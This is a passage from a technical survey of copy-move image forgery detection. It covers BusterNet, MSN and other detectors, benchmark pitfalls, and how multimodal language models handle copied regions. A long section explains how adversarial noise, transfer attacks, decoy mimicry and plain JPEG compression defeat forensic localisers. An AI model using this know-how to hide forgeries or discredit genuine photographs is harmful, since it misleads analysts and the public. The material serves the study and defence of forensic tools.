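Every location has a correlation of 1 with itself, and a location in a copied region should also have a high correlation with its counterpart. The branch sorts the 256 correlations for each location from highest to lowest. A copied location might give 1.00, 0.94, 0.41 and so on, while an ordinary one drops straight from 1.00 to 0.45. The network learns to recognise where the drop comes. The branch keeps only the values at certain percentiles of the sorted list, so it can also process images of other sizes.

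The grid has 32,640 pairs of locations, while overlapping 16 × 16 blocks in the same image would give about 1.7 billion. The coarse grid saves a lot of time, but its locations are 16 pixels apart, so a very small copy has little effect on it.

The manipulation branch has the same kind of feature layers but learns its own weights. It detects editing traces, such as an unnatural edge around a pasted object, whether or not the object appears twice. A fusion stage then combines the outputs of the two branches and labels each pixel as untouched, source or target. If two regions match and only one has editing traces, the one with traces is probably the target.

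### Synthetic training data and the 2018 results

The public collections of the time were too small to train such a network, and none marked source and target separately. Wu and colleagues therefore made 100,000 forgeries from two collections of photographs with outlined objects. Their program copied an object, rotated it by up to 30 degrees, resized it to between half and twice its size, and pasted it elsewhere in the same photograph. It blended some of the copies with Poisson editing. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish the forgeries from real photographs, and kept only the forgeries that fooled it.

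Each branch was trained separately, then the fusion stage, and finally the whole network. Compared with training everything at once, this raised the share of source pixels labelled correctly from 34% to 42%, and of target pixels from 47% to 54%. Accuracy over all pixels rose only from 92.7% to 93.0%, because most pixels were untouched.

A more realistic test used 1,313 copy-move forgeries from CASIA, a collection of manually edited images, along with the originals. BusterNet had an image-level F1 score of 76.0%, against 46.8% for the dense PatchMatch detector by Cozzolino and colleagues. The published precision and recall imply that BusterNet found about 970 forgeries and flagged about 270 originals, while the dense detector found about 400 forgeries and flagged only two originals. If 1% of a picture desk's images were forged, about 3% of BusterNet's alarms would be correct, compared with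 about two thirds of the dense detector's. The two-thirds estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms, but the older detector would clearly waste less of the desk's time.

The researchers also used CoMoFoD, which contains 200 forgeries in 25 versions each, including compressed, blurred and noisy ones. They counted a forgery as detected if the pixel F1 score exceeded 0.5. BusterNet detected 117 of the 200 basic versions, and the dense detector detected 93. The heaviest JPEG compression reduced BusterNet's total to 60.

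BusterNet was much worse at identifying the source and target. It labelled both correctly in only 179 of the 1,513 forgeries in the two collections, or 11.8%. In 625 it marked nothing, and in 657 it gave every marked region the same label. When it used both labels, it was right 77% of the time.

### Distinguishing the copy from the original

Wu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of two people who each hold a pistol. An investigator needs to know which gun is the copy, but finding that the guns match doesn't show this. If the forger only shifted the copy by a whole number of pixels, the two regions may be identical.

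Barni, Phan and Tondi (2019), in *Copy Move Source-Target Disambiguation through Multi-Branch CNNs*, relied on an existing detector to find matching regions and built a separate tool for identifying which region is the original, based on two kinds of trace.

One clue to which region is the copy comes from interpolation. Suppose a row of source pixels is 10, 50, 10 and 90, and the forger's software places the copy half a pixel off the grid. Each new pixel is the average of two neighbours, so the copy is 30, 30 and 50. Repeating the operation on the source reproduces the copy exactly. Averaging the copy's pixels to shift them back gives 30 and 40 where the source has 50 and 10, because the first averaging destroyed some of the detail. The tool therefore estimates the rotation and resizing between the regions, reconstructs each region from the other, and uses a network to assess which direction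 works better.

Comparing pixel errors directly would be simpler, but when Barni and colleagues tried it on CASIA images, it was correct for only 57.5% of them, compared with 77.1% for the network. The outlines and the estimated rotation are never exact, and the network handled these inaccuracies better.

A copy that has only been shifted has no interpolation traces, so a second network examines the edges of the two regions. The pixels just inside and just outside the target's edge come from different parts of the photograph, and the forger has often blurred the join, while the source's edge is a natural part of the scene. Barni and colleagues trained this network only on shifted copies, so it had to learn from the edges. The tool combines the two networks' scores and gives more weight to the interpolation score when it estimates a rotation of more than 15 degrees or a size change of more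 than 10%.

The table shows how often each network chose correctly when it had exact outlines of the two regions.

| Test images | Interpolation | Boundary | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, shifted only | 46.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Synthetic, rotated | 98.3% | 91.1% | 97.9% |
| Synthetic, resized | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| BusterNet's synthetic test set | 94.4% | 45.7% | 91.6% |
| CASIA | 69.0% | 67.2% | 75.9% |
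| Grip (80 shifted copies) | 53.8% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

The interpolation network did no better than guessing on shifted copies, as expected. The boundary network did no better than guessing on BusterNet's test set, probably because its training data had no Poisson blending. Accuracy was also much lower on CASIA than on the synthetic images.

In practice, the tool has to use outlines from a detector. The dense PatchMatch detector outlined two clear regions in only 482 of 1,276 CASIA forgeries, and the tool correctly identified the copy in 74% of those, or about 28% of all the forgeries. BusterNet outlined two clear regions in 688 images but assigned them different labels in only 126.

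### Scoring the target region alone

A detector's score depends heavily on whether the researchers count the source as part of the forgery. As noted earlier, perfectly outlining two equal regions gives a precision of only 0.5 if the target alone counts as forged. Recall is 1, so the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Barni and colleagues scored detectors this way. Those that marked both regions had F1 scores between 0.57 and 0.66 on five of the six test sets, close to the maximum of 0.67. When the researchers used their tool to choose one region, the score rose to about 0.9 on the synthetic images but only from 0.57 to 0.64 on CASIA.

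The smaller gain on CASIA makes sense. With perfect outlines, a correct choice scores 1 and a wrong choice scores 0, so the average F1 equals the share of correct choices. Marking both regions would score two thirds, so choosing one improves the score only if the tool is right more often than that. On CASIA it was right in about three quarters of cases. An analyst might still prefer to see both regions, since marking only the source would draw attention to the genuine gun.

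In papers on specialised copy-move detectors, the source and target regions usually both count as forged. Under that rule, a localiser that marked the target perfectly and nothing else would have a recall of 0.5 and again an F1 of 0.67.

### MSN and its false alarms

The network in *MSN*, by Jiang and colleagues, preserves the image position of each correlation, which BusterNet discards when it sorts its correlations. MSN keeps a 32 × 32 map of similarities for each location. In an authentic image, the map should have a single peak, where the location matches itself. In a copied region, it should have a second peak, with raised values around it because the neighbouring locations match too. MSN classifies each map together with the maps of the eight surrounding locations.

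Ordinary convolutional networks handle rotation poorly, so MSN also compares the image with versions of itself turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It handles changes of size by comparing the image with enlarged quarters of itself. Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 415,000 images with copied objects. They posted the paper in December 2025, but the manuscript dates from August 2022, so the detectors it compares with MSN are old. The table gives some of their F1 scores as percentages. ManTraNet is a general localiser that looks for many kinds of editing.

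| Detector | CASIA, pixels | CoMoFoD, pixels | CASIA, images | CoMoFoD, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zernike blocks | 29.26 | 7.28 | 56.22 | 31.36 |
| ManTraNet | 31.93 | 10.44 | 71.75 | 61.75 |
| BusterNet | 45.51 | 47.80 | 73.25 | 75.74 |
| MSN | 72.09 | 56.80 | 78.88 | 72.87 |

MSN produced much better masks than the others, but its advantage on whole images was small, and BusterNet still led on CoMoFoD. Flagging every CASIA image as forged would give an F1 of 66.7%. MSN found 94% of the CASIA forgeries with a precision of 68%, so it must have wrongly flagged about 590 of the 1,313 originals, or 45%. BusterNet flagged about 22% in the same comparison. MSN would therefore be more useful for locating a copy in a picture that an analyst already suspects than for screening a large archive.

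The new design also accounts for only part of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt BusterNet's method of reading the correlations inside their own system, and it scored 64.65% at the pixel level on CASIA, compared with 45.51% for the original BusterNet. Comparing rotated and enlarged versions added 2.1 points, and the similarity maps added another 5.4. Most of the gain therefore came from other changes, including more training images and a finer grid.

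MSN also shrinks each picture to 256 × 256 pixels before searching it. In a photograph 3,000 pixels wide, a copied object 64 pixels wide shrinks to about five pixels. Christlein and colleagues had already found that shrinking images made the older methods perform considerably worse.

Copies made inside a neural network were harder to find than ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues generated artificial scenes and forged each in two ways, by copying an object's pixels and by copying the generator's internal features so that it redrew the object. MSN's pixel F1 was 86.54% on the pixel copies and 49.10% on the redrawn ones. The score for Zernike blocks fell from 69.30% to 0.45%, since a redrawn object may look the same without matching in fine detail. Training on some reprocessed images improved results by only 3.5 and 1.1 points in two related tests.

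### Using an image generator as a detector

*Spectral Forensics of Diffusion Attention Graphs for Copy-Move Forgery Detection*, from April 2026, describes a method that isn't trained on forgeries. It runs an image once through the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and extracts the attention weights, which measure how strongly the generator relates each patch to every other patch.

The method treats the patches as points in a graph and the weights as the strengths of the links between them. It then calculates the normalised Laplacian,

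$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2},$$

where $A$ contains the link strengths, $D$ contains the total strength at each point, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of $L$ lie between 0 and 2 and describe how the graph is connected. A copied region should add a near-duplicate of part of the graph and shift the eigenvalues. The detector measures how far they lie from those of authentic images and combines the results from several layers of the generator.

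| Collection | Images tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RecodAI-LUC (scientific figures) | 1,282 | 0.606 |
| COVERAGE | 40 | 0.673 |
| MICC-F220 | 44 | 0.752 |
| CoMoFoD | 80 | 0.774 |

An AUC of 0.606 means a random forgery scores higher than a random authentic image about 61% of the time. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector caught 12.1% of the forgeries in RecodAI-LUC and 32.5% in CoMoFoD. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings separately for each collection and selected layers by their AUC on validation images. They acknowledge that trained detectors often exceed an AUC of 0.9 and that theirs can't locate the copied region.

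The repetition test described earlier is more informative than these headline scores. It compared 600 forgeries with two groups of 100 authentic images, sorted by how closely each image matched shifted versions of itself. The forgeries averaged 0.765, and the repetitive authentic images averaged 0.454.

Other tests in the paper raise doubts about whether the detector responds mainly to duplication. When the researchers duplicated random patches in images, the mean score was only 0.363, below the score for untouched repetitive images and about the same as for JPEG compression alone (0.375). Shuffling the link strengths should have destroyed any duplicated part of the graph, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.628 to 0.627. The researchers had also expected forgeries to have more eigenvalues near 1, but found fewer. The detector separates forged images from authentic ones to some extent, but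 these results suggest that it may be using some difference other than duplication.

### General localisers on copied regions

A general localiser looks for any sign of editing, so an analyst doesn't need to know in advance whether someone copied, spliced or inpainted a region. Copied regions can be harder for it to find because they share their camera, light and noise with the rest of the picture.

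In *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several general localisers, including their own, RITA. The table shows F1 scores after training on images from the CASIA family. Coverage is the copy-move collection called COVERAGE above, and Columbia contains splices.

| Localiser | CASIA v1 | Coverage | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
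| CAT-Net | 0.581 | 0.296 | 0.584 |
| TruFor | 0.721 | 0.419 | 0.865 |
| Mesorch | 0.740 | 0.326 | 0.726 |
| RITA | 0.522 | 0.443 | 0.756 |

All four did much worse on Coverage than on Columbia. Training on a wider mixture of images raised Mesorch's score on Coverage to 0.586 and RITA's to 0.566. These scores can't be compared directly with MSN's on CASIA, because the images and probably the scoring rules differ.

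In Jiang and colleagues' more direct comparison, ManTraNet's pixel F1 on CoMoFoD was 10.44%, against 56.80% for MSN. The scoring counts both the source and the copy as forged, which puts a general localiser like ManTraNet at a disadvantage because the source pixels are genuine. However, if the two regions were the same size, perfectly outlining the copy alone would still have scored about 67%. Specialised detectors therefore seem clearly better at finding copied regions, although ManTraNet dates from 2019 and a newer general localiser would probably narrow the gap.

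### Multi-step edits and the SAFE challenge

A forger may erase one object, insert another and then blend the edges. Most localisers mark all these edits in a single mask, but RITA predicts a series of masks, each adding another edited region. Zhu and colleagues trained it for this task on 3,680 images made by applying several random copy-move operations to CASIA images, sometimes one inside another.

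They tested it on a new collection, HSIM. GPT-4o planned each series of edits, GPT-Image-1 carried them out, and people repaired places that the generator had changed by accident. RITA's score is the overlap between its masks and the true ones, measured by F1, multiplied by a penalty for predicting the wrong number of steps:

$$\text{score} = F_{1,\text{match}} \times \exp\left(-0.1\,\frac{(T_p - T_g)^2}{T_g}\right)$$

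Here $T_p$ is the predicted number of steps and $T_g$ is the true number. Predicting three steps instead of five would reduce the score by about 8%. The best version of RITA scored 0.469, and its overlap before the penalty was 0.476. Miscounting the steps therefore lowered its score by only 0.007, and poor masks account for nearly all of its shortfall from a perfect score.

Zhu and colleagues call RITA a solid baseline for later work. RITA's score of 0.469 is still too low for an analyst to rely on its account of how someone edited a picture. The copied patches in its training data also differ greatly from edits by GPT-Image-1, so more suitable training data might improve RITA. The researchers compared only versions of RITA on HSIM, so it is unclear how other localisers would do.

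The SAFE challenge, a competition for image-edit detectors, was part of a computer vision conference in early 2026. Its organiser, UL Research Institutes, had entrants upload each detector as a web service instead of submitting answers for a set of images. This makes it harder to tune a detector to the test images.

A team from Milan came first in every task of the challenge, according to Politecnico di Milano's *ISPL-Realynx Ranks First Across All Tasks in SAFE 2026 Image Forensics Challenge* (2026). Its system detects whether someone has altered an image, identifies the type of alteration and marks the edited area. The university announced the ranking without scores, so even the winning system may have missed many edits. The ranking also doesn't measure how well the system detects copied regions in particular.

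### Results on unfamiliar images

Neural detectors often do well on images like their training data and much worse on others. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, Mesorch scored 0.740 on CASIA v1, which resembles its training images, but averaged 0.346 on six other collections. RITA scored lower than Mesorch on CASIA v1, at 0.522, but higher on the other six, averaging 0.514, so a ranking based on CASIA v1 alone would not show its advantage there.

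The drop can be far greater when networks must tell the source region from the target. *Can Deep Network Balance Copy-Move Forgery Detection and Distinguishment?* (Chang, 2023) compared networks trained on BusterNet's synthetic forgeries. DOA-GAN, a network from 2020, had an F1 of 81.28% for target pixels on held-out forgeries from that collection, but only 3.42% on CoMoFoD. Chang's own network fell from 70.92% to 10.57%. BusterNet scored about 27% on both, which was the lowest of the three on the held-out forgeries but the highest on CoMoFoD.

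DOA-GAN could still find copied regions in CoMoFoD. When Chang counted source and target together, the network passed the 0.5 threshold on 89 of the 200 basic forgeries. It had mainly lost the ability to tell source from target. This is probably because a copied region resembles its source whatever software the forger used, while the traces around its edge depend on the software and the blending. A network trained on one program's forgeries can learn that program's traces, which help little with forgeries made by hand.

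Test collections can also be less varied than their size suggests. CoMoFoD's 5,000 forged images are 25 versions each of only 200 forgeries, so they test resistance to compression and blurring much better than they test performance on varied forgeries. *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?* (2026) criticises BusterNet's synthetic images as often visibly unrealistic and notes that they are no longer publicly available. The same paper introduces CMFD_Anything, with 200,000 forged and 100,000 authentic high-resolution images, and states that the collection will record the source, target and transformation for each copy.

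A larger collection should help with training. But the researchers made all the CMFD_Anything forgeries by duplicating outlined objects in two similar ways, then divided the images into training, validation and test sets. A network could therefore do well on the test set by learning how those forgeries were made, as DOA-GAN apparently did on an earlier test. Testing the network on forgeries by people who had no part in making the training data would better predict how it would perform at a news agency.

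## Adversarial noise against neural forgery detectors

Neural forgery detectors often fail on images unlike their training data, even when nobody is trying to fool them. A forger can also make them fail by adding adversarial noise. The keypoint attacks described earlier altered small patches to defeat SIFT, and Pixle overwrites a few pixels to change a classifier's label. Adversarial noise usually changes most of the pixels, but so slightly that the forgery looks the same.

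### How the noise lowers a score

A localiser $f$ takes an image $x$ and gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means forged. The forger looks for a change $\delta$ that brings all the scores close to 0:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,\mathbf{0}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the scores are from $\mathbf{0}$, a map that marks nothing as forged, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. Some attacks limit the total change to the picture instead.

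Suppose a simple localiser adds up the weighted values of the 25 pixels around each point and converts the total $z$ into a score, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A forged pixel with $z = 0.8$ gets a score of 0.69, above the usual threshold of 0.5. If every weight is either 0.04 or −0.04, changing each of the 25 pixels by one grey level in whichever direction lowers $z$ reduces it by 25 × 0.04 = 1. This brings $z$ to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, so the localiser misses the pixel. Random changes of one grey level would mostly cancel out, typically moving $z$ by only about 0.2 and leaving the score well above 0.5. A real network is far more complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of it can use its gradients to find which way to change each pixel.

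### Detectors of resizing and filtering

The first studies attacked detectors that detect processing of a whole image, such as resizing or blurring. These studies are somewhat relevant to copy-move forgery because forgers often resize the copied region and soften its edge.

*Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against CNN-based Image Forgery Detectors* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2018) tested four detectors on 128 × 128 pixel patches. Bayar2016, Cozzolino2017 and the much deeper Xception are neural networks, while SPAM feeds hand-designed statistics about neighbouring pixels to a conventional classifier. The noise changed pixels by a single grey level, the smallest change that survives when pixel values are saved as whole numbers. The table shows the share of processed patches that each detector caught.

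| Processing | Noise made for | SPAM | Bayar2016 | Cozzolino2017 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged by 50% | No noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Enlarged by 50% | Bayar2016 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Enlarged by 50% | Xception | 11.6% | 13.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 7 × 7 median filter | No noise | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 × 7 median filter | Bayar2016 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 26.6% |
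| 7 × 7 median filter | Xception | 99.3% | 24.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

On enlarged patches, noise made for one network defeated almost every detector, including SPAM, which is not a neural network. On median-filtered patches, it worked against the network it was made for, but SPAM and Cozzolino2017 still detected nearly all of them. Gragnaniello and colleagues concluded that, at least in this case, the noise exploited weaknesses of one detector and did not restore the statistics of an untouched image. They then trained a generative network to restore those statistics. None of the four detectors detected even half of the median-filtered patches this network had processed.

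One defence is to make the attacker fool several classifiers at once. The one-and-a-half-class (1.5C) classifier contains one classifier trained to separate authentic images from processed ones, a second trained only on authentic images, and a third trained only on processed images. A final classifier combines their scores into a decision. An attacked image may fool the first classifier and still look unlike any authentic image, in which case the system should reject it.

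*On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier* (Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, 2023) tested the system against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the defence. The attack got all 100 enlarged patches past the final classifier, although only 19 of them fooled the classifier trained on authentic images.

They traced this to three design flaws. The system did not put the three scores on a common scale, so the one with the widest range could outweigh the others. The final classifier also accepted too many combinations of scores, including some that the individual classifiers had rejected. And it gave its highest confidence to middling scores, so a moderately convincing fake could rate higher than an image that all three classifiers firmly accepted. Lorch and colleagues replaced the final classifier with a simple rule that accepts an image only if all three scores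 pass.

The table shows the root-mean-square change per pixel, in grey levels, that an attacker had to make to an enlarged patch. In the right-hand column, the fake had to score as high as the 90th percentile of authentic images.

| Detector | Barely accepted | Accepted with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| Ordinary classifier using SPAM | 0.193 | 0.355 |
| Original 1.5C classifier | 0.224 | 0.329 |
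| 1.5C with the new rule | 0.264 | 0.476 |

Fooling the repaired system required more than six times as much change as fooling the neural network. Most of that advantage comes from the SPAM statistics, since the ordinary classifier that used them already required nearly five times as much. The attack still worked on at least 99 of the 100 patches. A change of 0.476 is equivalent to altering about a quarter of the pixels by one grey level, which nobody would see.

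### Attacks on localisers

A localiser is a harder target because the attacker has to change its scores over a whole region. *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization* (2020) describes an attack on three splice localisers that divide a picture into hundreds or thousands of patches and compare them. It altered the networks' descriptions of the patches. Noise made for one localiser, EXIF-SC, also greatly reduced the performance of another, SpliceRadar.

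*Transferable Adversarial Attack on Image Tampering Localization* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to localisers trained to outline altered regions directly. The researchers made noise using full knowledge of one localiser, OSN, then ran the same images through five others. The table gives pixel F1 scores before and after the attack. Coverage contains copy-move forgeries, while Columbia and DSO contain splices.

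| Localiser | Coverage (copy-move) | Columbia (splicing) | DSO (splicing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSN (the target) | 0.26 → 0.11 | 0.71 → 0.12 | 0.47 → 0.01 |
| MVSS | 0.45 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.17 |
| PSCC | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.62 → 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.00 |
| CAT | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.04 |
| TruFor | 0.53 → 0.34 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.35 |
| Noiseprint | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.36 → 0.16 | 0.29 → 0.04 |

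The attack lowered the average score of the five localisers it did not target from 0.37 to 0.23 on copy-move forgeries, from 0.64 to 0.54 on the Columbia splices, and from 0.47 to 0.12 on the DSO splices. The results on the two splicing collections differ too much to show whether noise hides copied regions better or worse than spliced ones. OSN was poor at finding copied regions even before the attack.

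CAT scored higher after the attack than before it on two of the three collections. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its very different design and its insensitivity to small changes. Those traits could explain an unchanged score but not a higher one, and CAT lost most of its score on the third collection, DSO.

The noise was stronger than in the 2018 study. It typically changed pixels by four to five grey levels, which Wang and colleagues judged hard to see in their example images.

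All six localisers look for any kind of editing. None of the studies in this section tested adversarial noise against a network built to find copied regions, such as Wu and colleagues' BusterNet. Such a network compares parts of the picture with each other, so the noise would have to stop it from matching the copy to its source and also hide any editing traces. An attacker with a copy of the network could try this using its gradients, but how much noise it would take is unknown.

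### Attacking an unknown detector

A forger usually doesn't know which detector an analyst will use. Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021), in *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*, review evidence that attacks built against one network often fail against another with a different design or training data. Even changing the categories into which a network sorts images can defeat an attack.

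Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a generative network to fool several substitute detectors at once. They report that its output also fooled detectors whose designs and training data the attacker had not seen. Their attack hides a single operation such as resizing or median filtering, not a copied region.

More recently, developers have made such attacks easier by building detectors on the same public models. *ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied forgery localisers adapted from the Segment Anything Model, a large public model that outlines objects. Adapting such a model usually leaves most of it unchanged. Noise computed using only the public model, without access to the localisers or their training data, significantly degraded the localisers' performance.

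As a defence, Peng and colleagues added a small network that estimates whether an image contains adversarial noise. A score above 0.5 switches on extra components trained to correct the disturbed features. Otherwise, the localiser works normally. They report that their localiser resisted several attacks better than existing ones. The switch is a weak point because an attacker who knew about it could try to keep the score below 0.5.

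### Retraining on attacked images

Adversarial training, which helped only partly against Pixle, is also a common defence for forensic detectors. *Evading Detection Actively* (Zhuo, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that a localiser retrained on attacked images can usually resist the same attack. The paper also reports that ordinary noise often inverts the mask, so that the localiser marks the background as forged and the pasted object as authentic. An expert could still recognise the object's outline in the inverted mask and become suspicious.

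They designed their own attack to avoid both problems. They trained a network to hide editing traces from a localiser that also kept learning, so the attack had to keep working as the localiser changed. They report that it deceived leading localisers, including retrained ones. The network also learned to confine its changes to the forged region. Wang and colleagues instead spread their noise over the whole picture, because they thought a local change might leave a new inconsistency.

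Retraining a detector works best against attacks that the developer already has. A fair test would let the attacker respond to the retrained detector, but many studies don't include one. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (2025) criticises the field for often scoring detectors on clean images without worst-case changes. *ForensicFormer* (2026) presents a detector whose training includes an adversarial stage, but warns that white-box attacks adapted to the detector may still succeed.

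### Cancelling the noise

Retraining a localiser also takes a lot of computation and can make it worse on clean images. *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, June 2025) proposes leaving the localiser unchanged and processing the image first. A module adds a small change to the image that should cancel the attacker's.

The researchers first tried compressing, resizing or filtering the attacked images, or adding random noise, but this barely helped against one attack and helped only moderately against another. Attacked and clean forgeries had almost the same distribution of pixel values but clearly different internal features in the localiser. The researchers therefore trained the module in two stages to repair those features.

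In the first stage, feature alignment, the module learns to alter an attacked forgery so that the localiser extracts features similar to those of the same forgery without noise. Peng and colleagues matched features from the middle layers of the network. With a localiser called CoDE, this stage alone restored 91% of the normal F1 score against a simple attack. Training the module instead to restore the original pixels recovered only 51%.

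The second stage, mask-guided refinement, improves the outlines. The module processes both the attacked forgery and the clean one, and learns to make the localiser's mask for each match the one it originally drew for the clean forgery. This also teaches the module to do little harm to clean images. The researchers used the localiser's own mask, including its mistakes, because training on the true mask risked teaching the module patterns unrelated to the noise.

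The module was trained on only one attack, FGSM, and tested on six. The table shows CoDE's average F1 score as a percentage of its score on clean forgeries.

| Attack | Main idea | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | A single step | 24.3% | 99.7% |
| C&W | Optimises towards an empty mask | 8.9% | 94.9% |
| BIM | Many small steps | 3.3% | 95.9% |
| PGD | Small steps from a random start | 3.5% | 94.7% |
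| MI-FGSM | Small steps with momentum | 2.6% | 96.9% |
| PGN | Small steps that avoid steep gradients | 4.2% | 95.0% |

Results were also generally good for three other localisers, though MVSS-Net recovered only 81% to 89% of its score on the Columbia splices. On clean forgeries, the four localisers averaged 94% to 99% of their normal scores.

Some of the recovered scores are suspiciously high. On CASIA v1, MVSS-Net scored 16.5% better on forgeries that had been attacked with FGSM and then repaired than on the untouched forgeries, possibly because the researchers used the true mask to compute the FGSM noise. The noise may have carried traces of the mask's outline that the repair module could have learned to use. If so, the test somewhat overstates how well the module would work against noise made in another way.

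The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the localiser but did not account for the module when making the noise. An attacker who knew about the module could target it and the localiser as one system. Lorch and colleagues tested the 1.5C classifier in this way, and it failed on nearly every image. Peng and colleagues' results don't show whether their module would do better. They also include no separate score for copy-move forgeries, because two of the test collections contain only splices and the other two mix several kinds of forgery.

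### Making a detector mark the wrong place

An attacker may want the localiser to mark the wrong region rather than nothing. In *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) hid the splice in a forged photograph and made the localiser mark a decoy in an untouched part of it. In one example, a person had been added to the photograph, but after the attack the localiser marked a different person who was in the original.

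One attack targets EXIF-SC and Noiseprint, which compute a description of each part of an image from traces left by the camera and its processing, then look for parts that differ from the rest. The attack shifts the description of a decoy area towards that of a forged area, and shifts all other descriptions, including the real splice's, towards that of an authentic area. The attack is gray-box because it needs only the part of the localiser that computes the descriptions.

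The table shows the AUC for each region before and after the attack.

| Localiser and collection | Decoy | Real splice |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint, DSO-1 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.68 |
| Noiseprint, Columbia | 0.40 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.55 |
| EXIF-SC, DSO-1 | 0.48 → 0.93 | 0.82 → 0.66 |
| EXIF-SC, Columbia | 0.34 → 0.98 | 0.94 → 0.64 |

The real splice still scored slightly higher than its surroundings, but an analyst could hardly have used the difference. Even at the threshold that outlined the splice best, the localiser also marked more than half of the untouched background.

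Using a second localiser would have helped, because noise made for Noiseprint barely affected how well EXIF-SC found the real splice. But when Boato and colleagues attacked the two localisers one after the other, both marked the decoy, with an AUC of at least 0.92 in every case. Similarly, a forger in the earlier experiment could defeat block and keypoint detectors by preparing for both.

The same method might be used to discredit a genuine photograph. Boato and colleagues report results only for spliced pictures, so they don't show this directly, but the decoys were authentic areas. For EXIF-SC, they derived the "forged" description from authentic parts of the picture alone, so that version might work unchanged on a genuine photograph. For Noiseprint, they used the real splice, so an attacker would need a substitute. They also warn that someone could feed a detector many such images, causing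 so many false alarms that people would stop trusting it.

A claim of copy-move forgery is easier to check than claims of other kinds of forgery, because a copied region must have a source in the same image. If a localiser marks one person in a crowd and a search finds no matching area, the mask is poor evidence that the person was copied from elsewhere in the picture, though it could still reflect a splice or inpainting.

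### Ordinary compression and deliberate noise

The compression and resizing that social networks apply can also make localisers fail. Wang and colleagues compared their noise with ordinary processing on CASIA v1, which contains both splices and copy-move forgeries. The table gives pixel F1 scores and PSNR, a measure of picture quality.

| Treatment | OSN | MVSS | PSCC | CAT | TruFor | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
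| None | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.69 | – |
| JPEG, quality 55 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 30.4 dB |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 26.9 dB |
| Median filter, then JPEG | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 26.1 dB |
| Noise made for OSN | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 35.5 dB |

For the four localisers that the noise did not target, JPEG compression and the noise each reduced the average score from 0.58 to 0.30. A forger who doesn't know which localiser the analyst uses might therefore do as well by saving the picture at low quality, which takes no expertise. The main advantage of the noise in that case is that the picture looks better.

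The noise was far more effective against OSN itself. OSN's developers had trained it to cope with the processing that social networks apply, and it kept about half of its score after JPEG compression but only about an eighth after the noise. Training a localiser to withstand accidental damage evidently does not prepare it for deliberate noise.

Some attacks still work after the picture is compressed, as can happen when it is uploaded. *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance* (2026) reports an attack that remained effective after JPEG compression at quality 50 and, against most detectors, after blurring. The researchers could not test two detectors properly because they often gave the same verdict on authentic and inauthentic images when image quality was low. *ForensicFormer*'s detector held up better, but it was right about only 73.1% of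 images after compression at quality 70.

These tests imitate social networks with fixed settings, but real platforms combine resizing and compression in ways that vary and change over time. An analyst can often tell that a file has been heavily compressed and, as Lorch and colleagues suggest, decline to draw a conclusion. Adversarial noise is harder to notice, because the picture still looks like a good-quality file and an empty mask looks like a normal result for an authentic photograph.

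## Multimodal language models asked about copied regions

The detectors described so far return a score or a mask. A multimodal language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words, so anyone can ask it whether part of a photograph is a copy.

A multimodal language model usually has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them with the question and writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. *ForgeryGPT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the image encoder from CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions.

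Training on captions may explain why a model can describe a copied object correctly and still miss the copying. If a forger copies a ship in a harbour and pastes it beside another pier, the caption "two ships in a harbour" fits the forgery as well as it would fit a genuine photograph. Learning to match captions therefore does little to preserve the fine details that distinguish an exact copy from a second ship of the same design.

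In *ForgerySleuth*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that these models have learned a lot about what the world looks like but make poor use of low-level traces such as noise. They showed GPT-4o a photograph of a person with a dog's head, holding a fish. The model identified the head as an edit but also called the size of the fish abnormal, although the fish was unaltered. Looking for oddities can expose an absurd splice, but it doesn't help with a copied ship on open water, because the ship doesn't look out of place.

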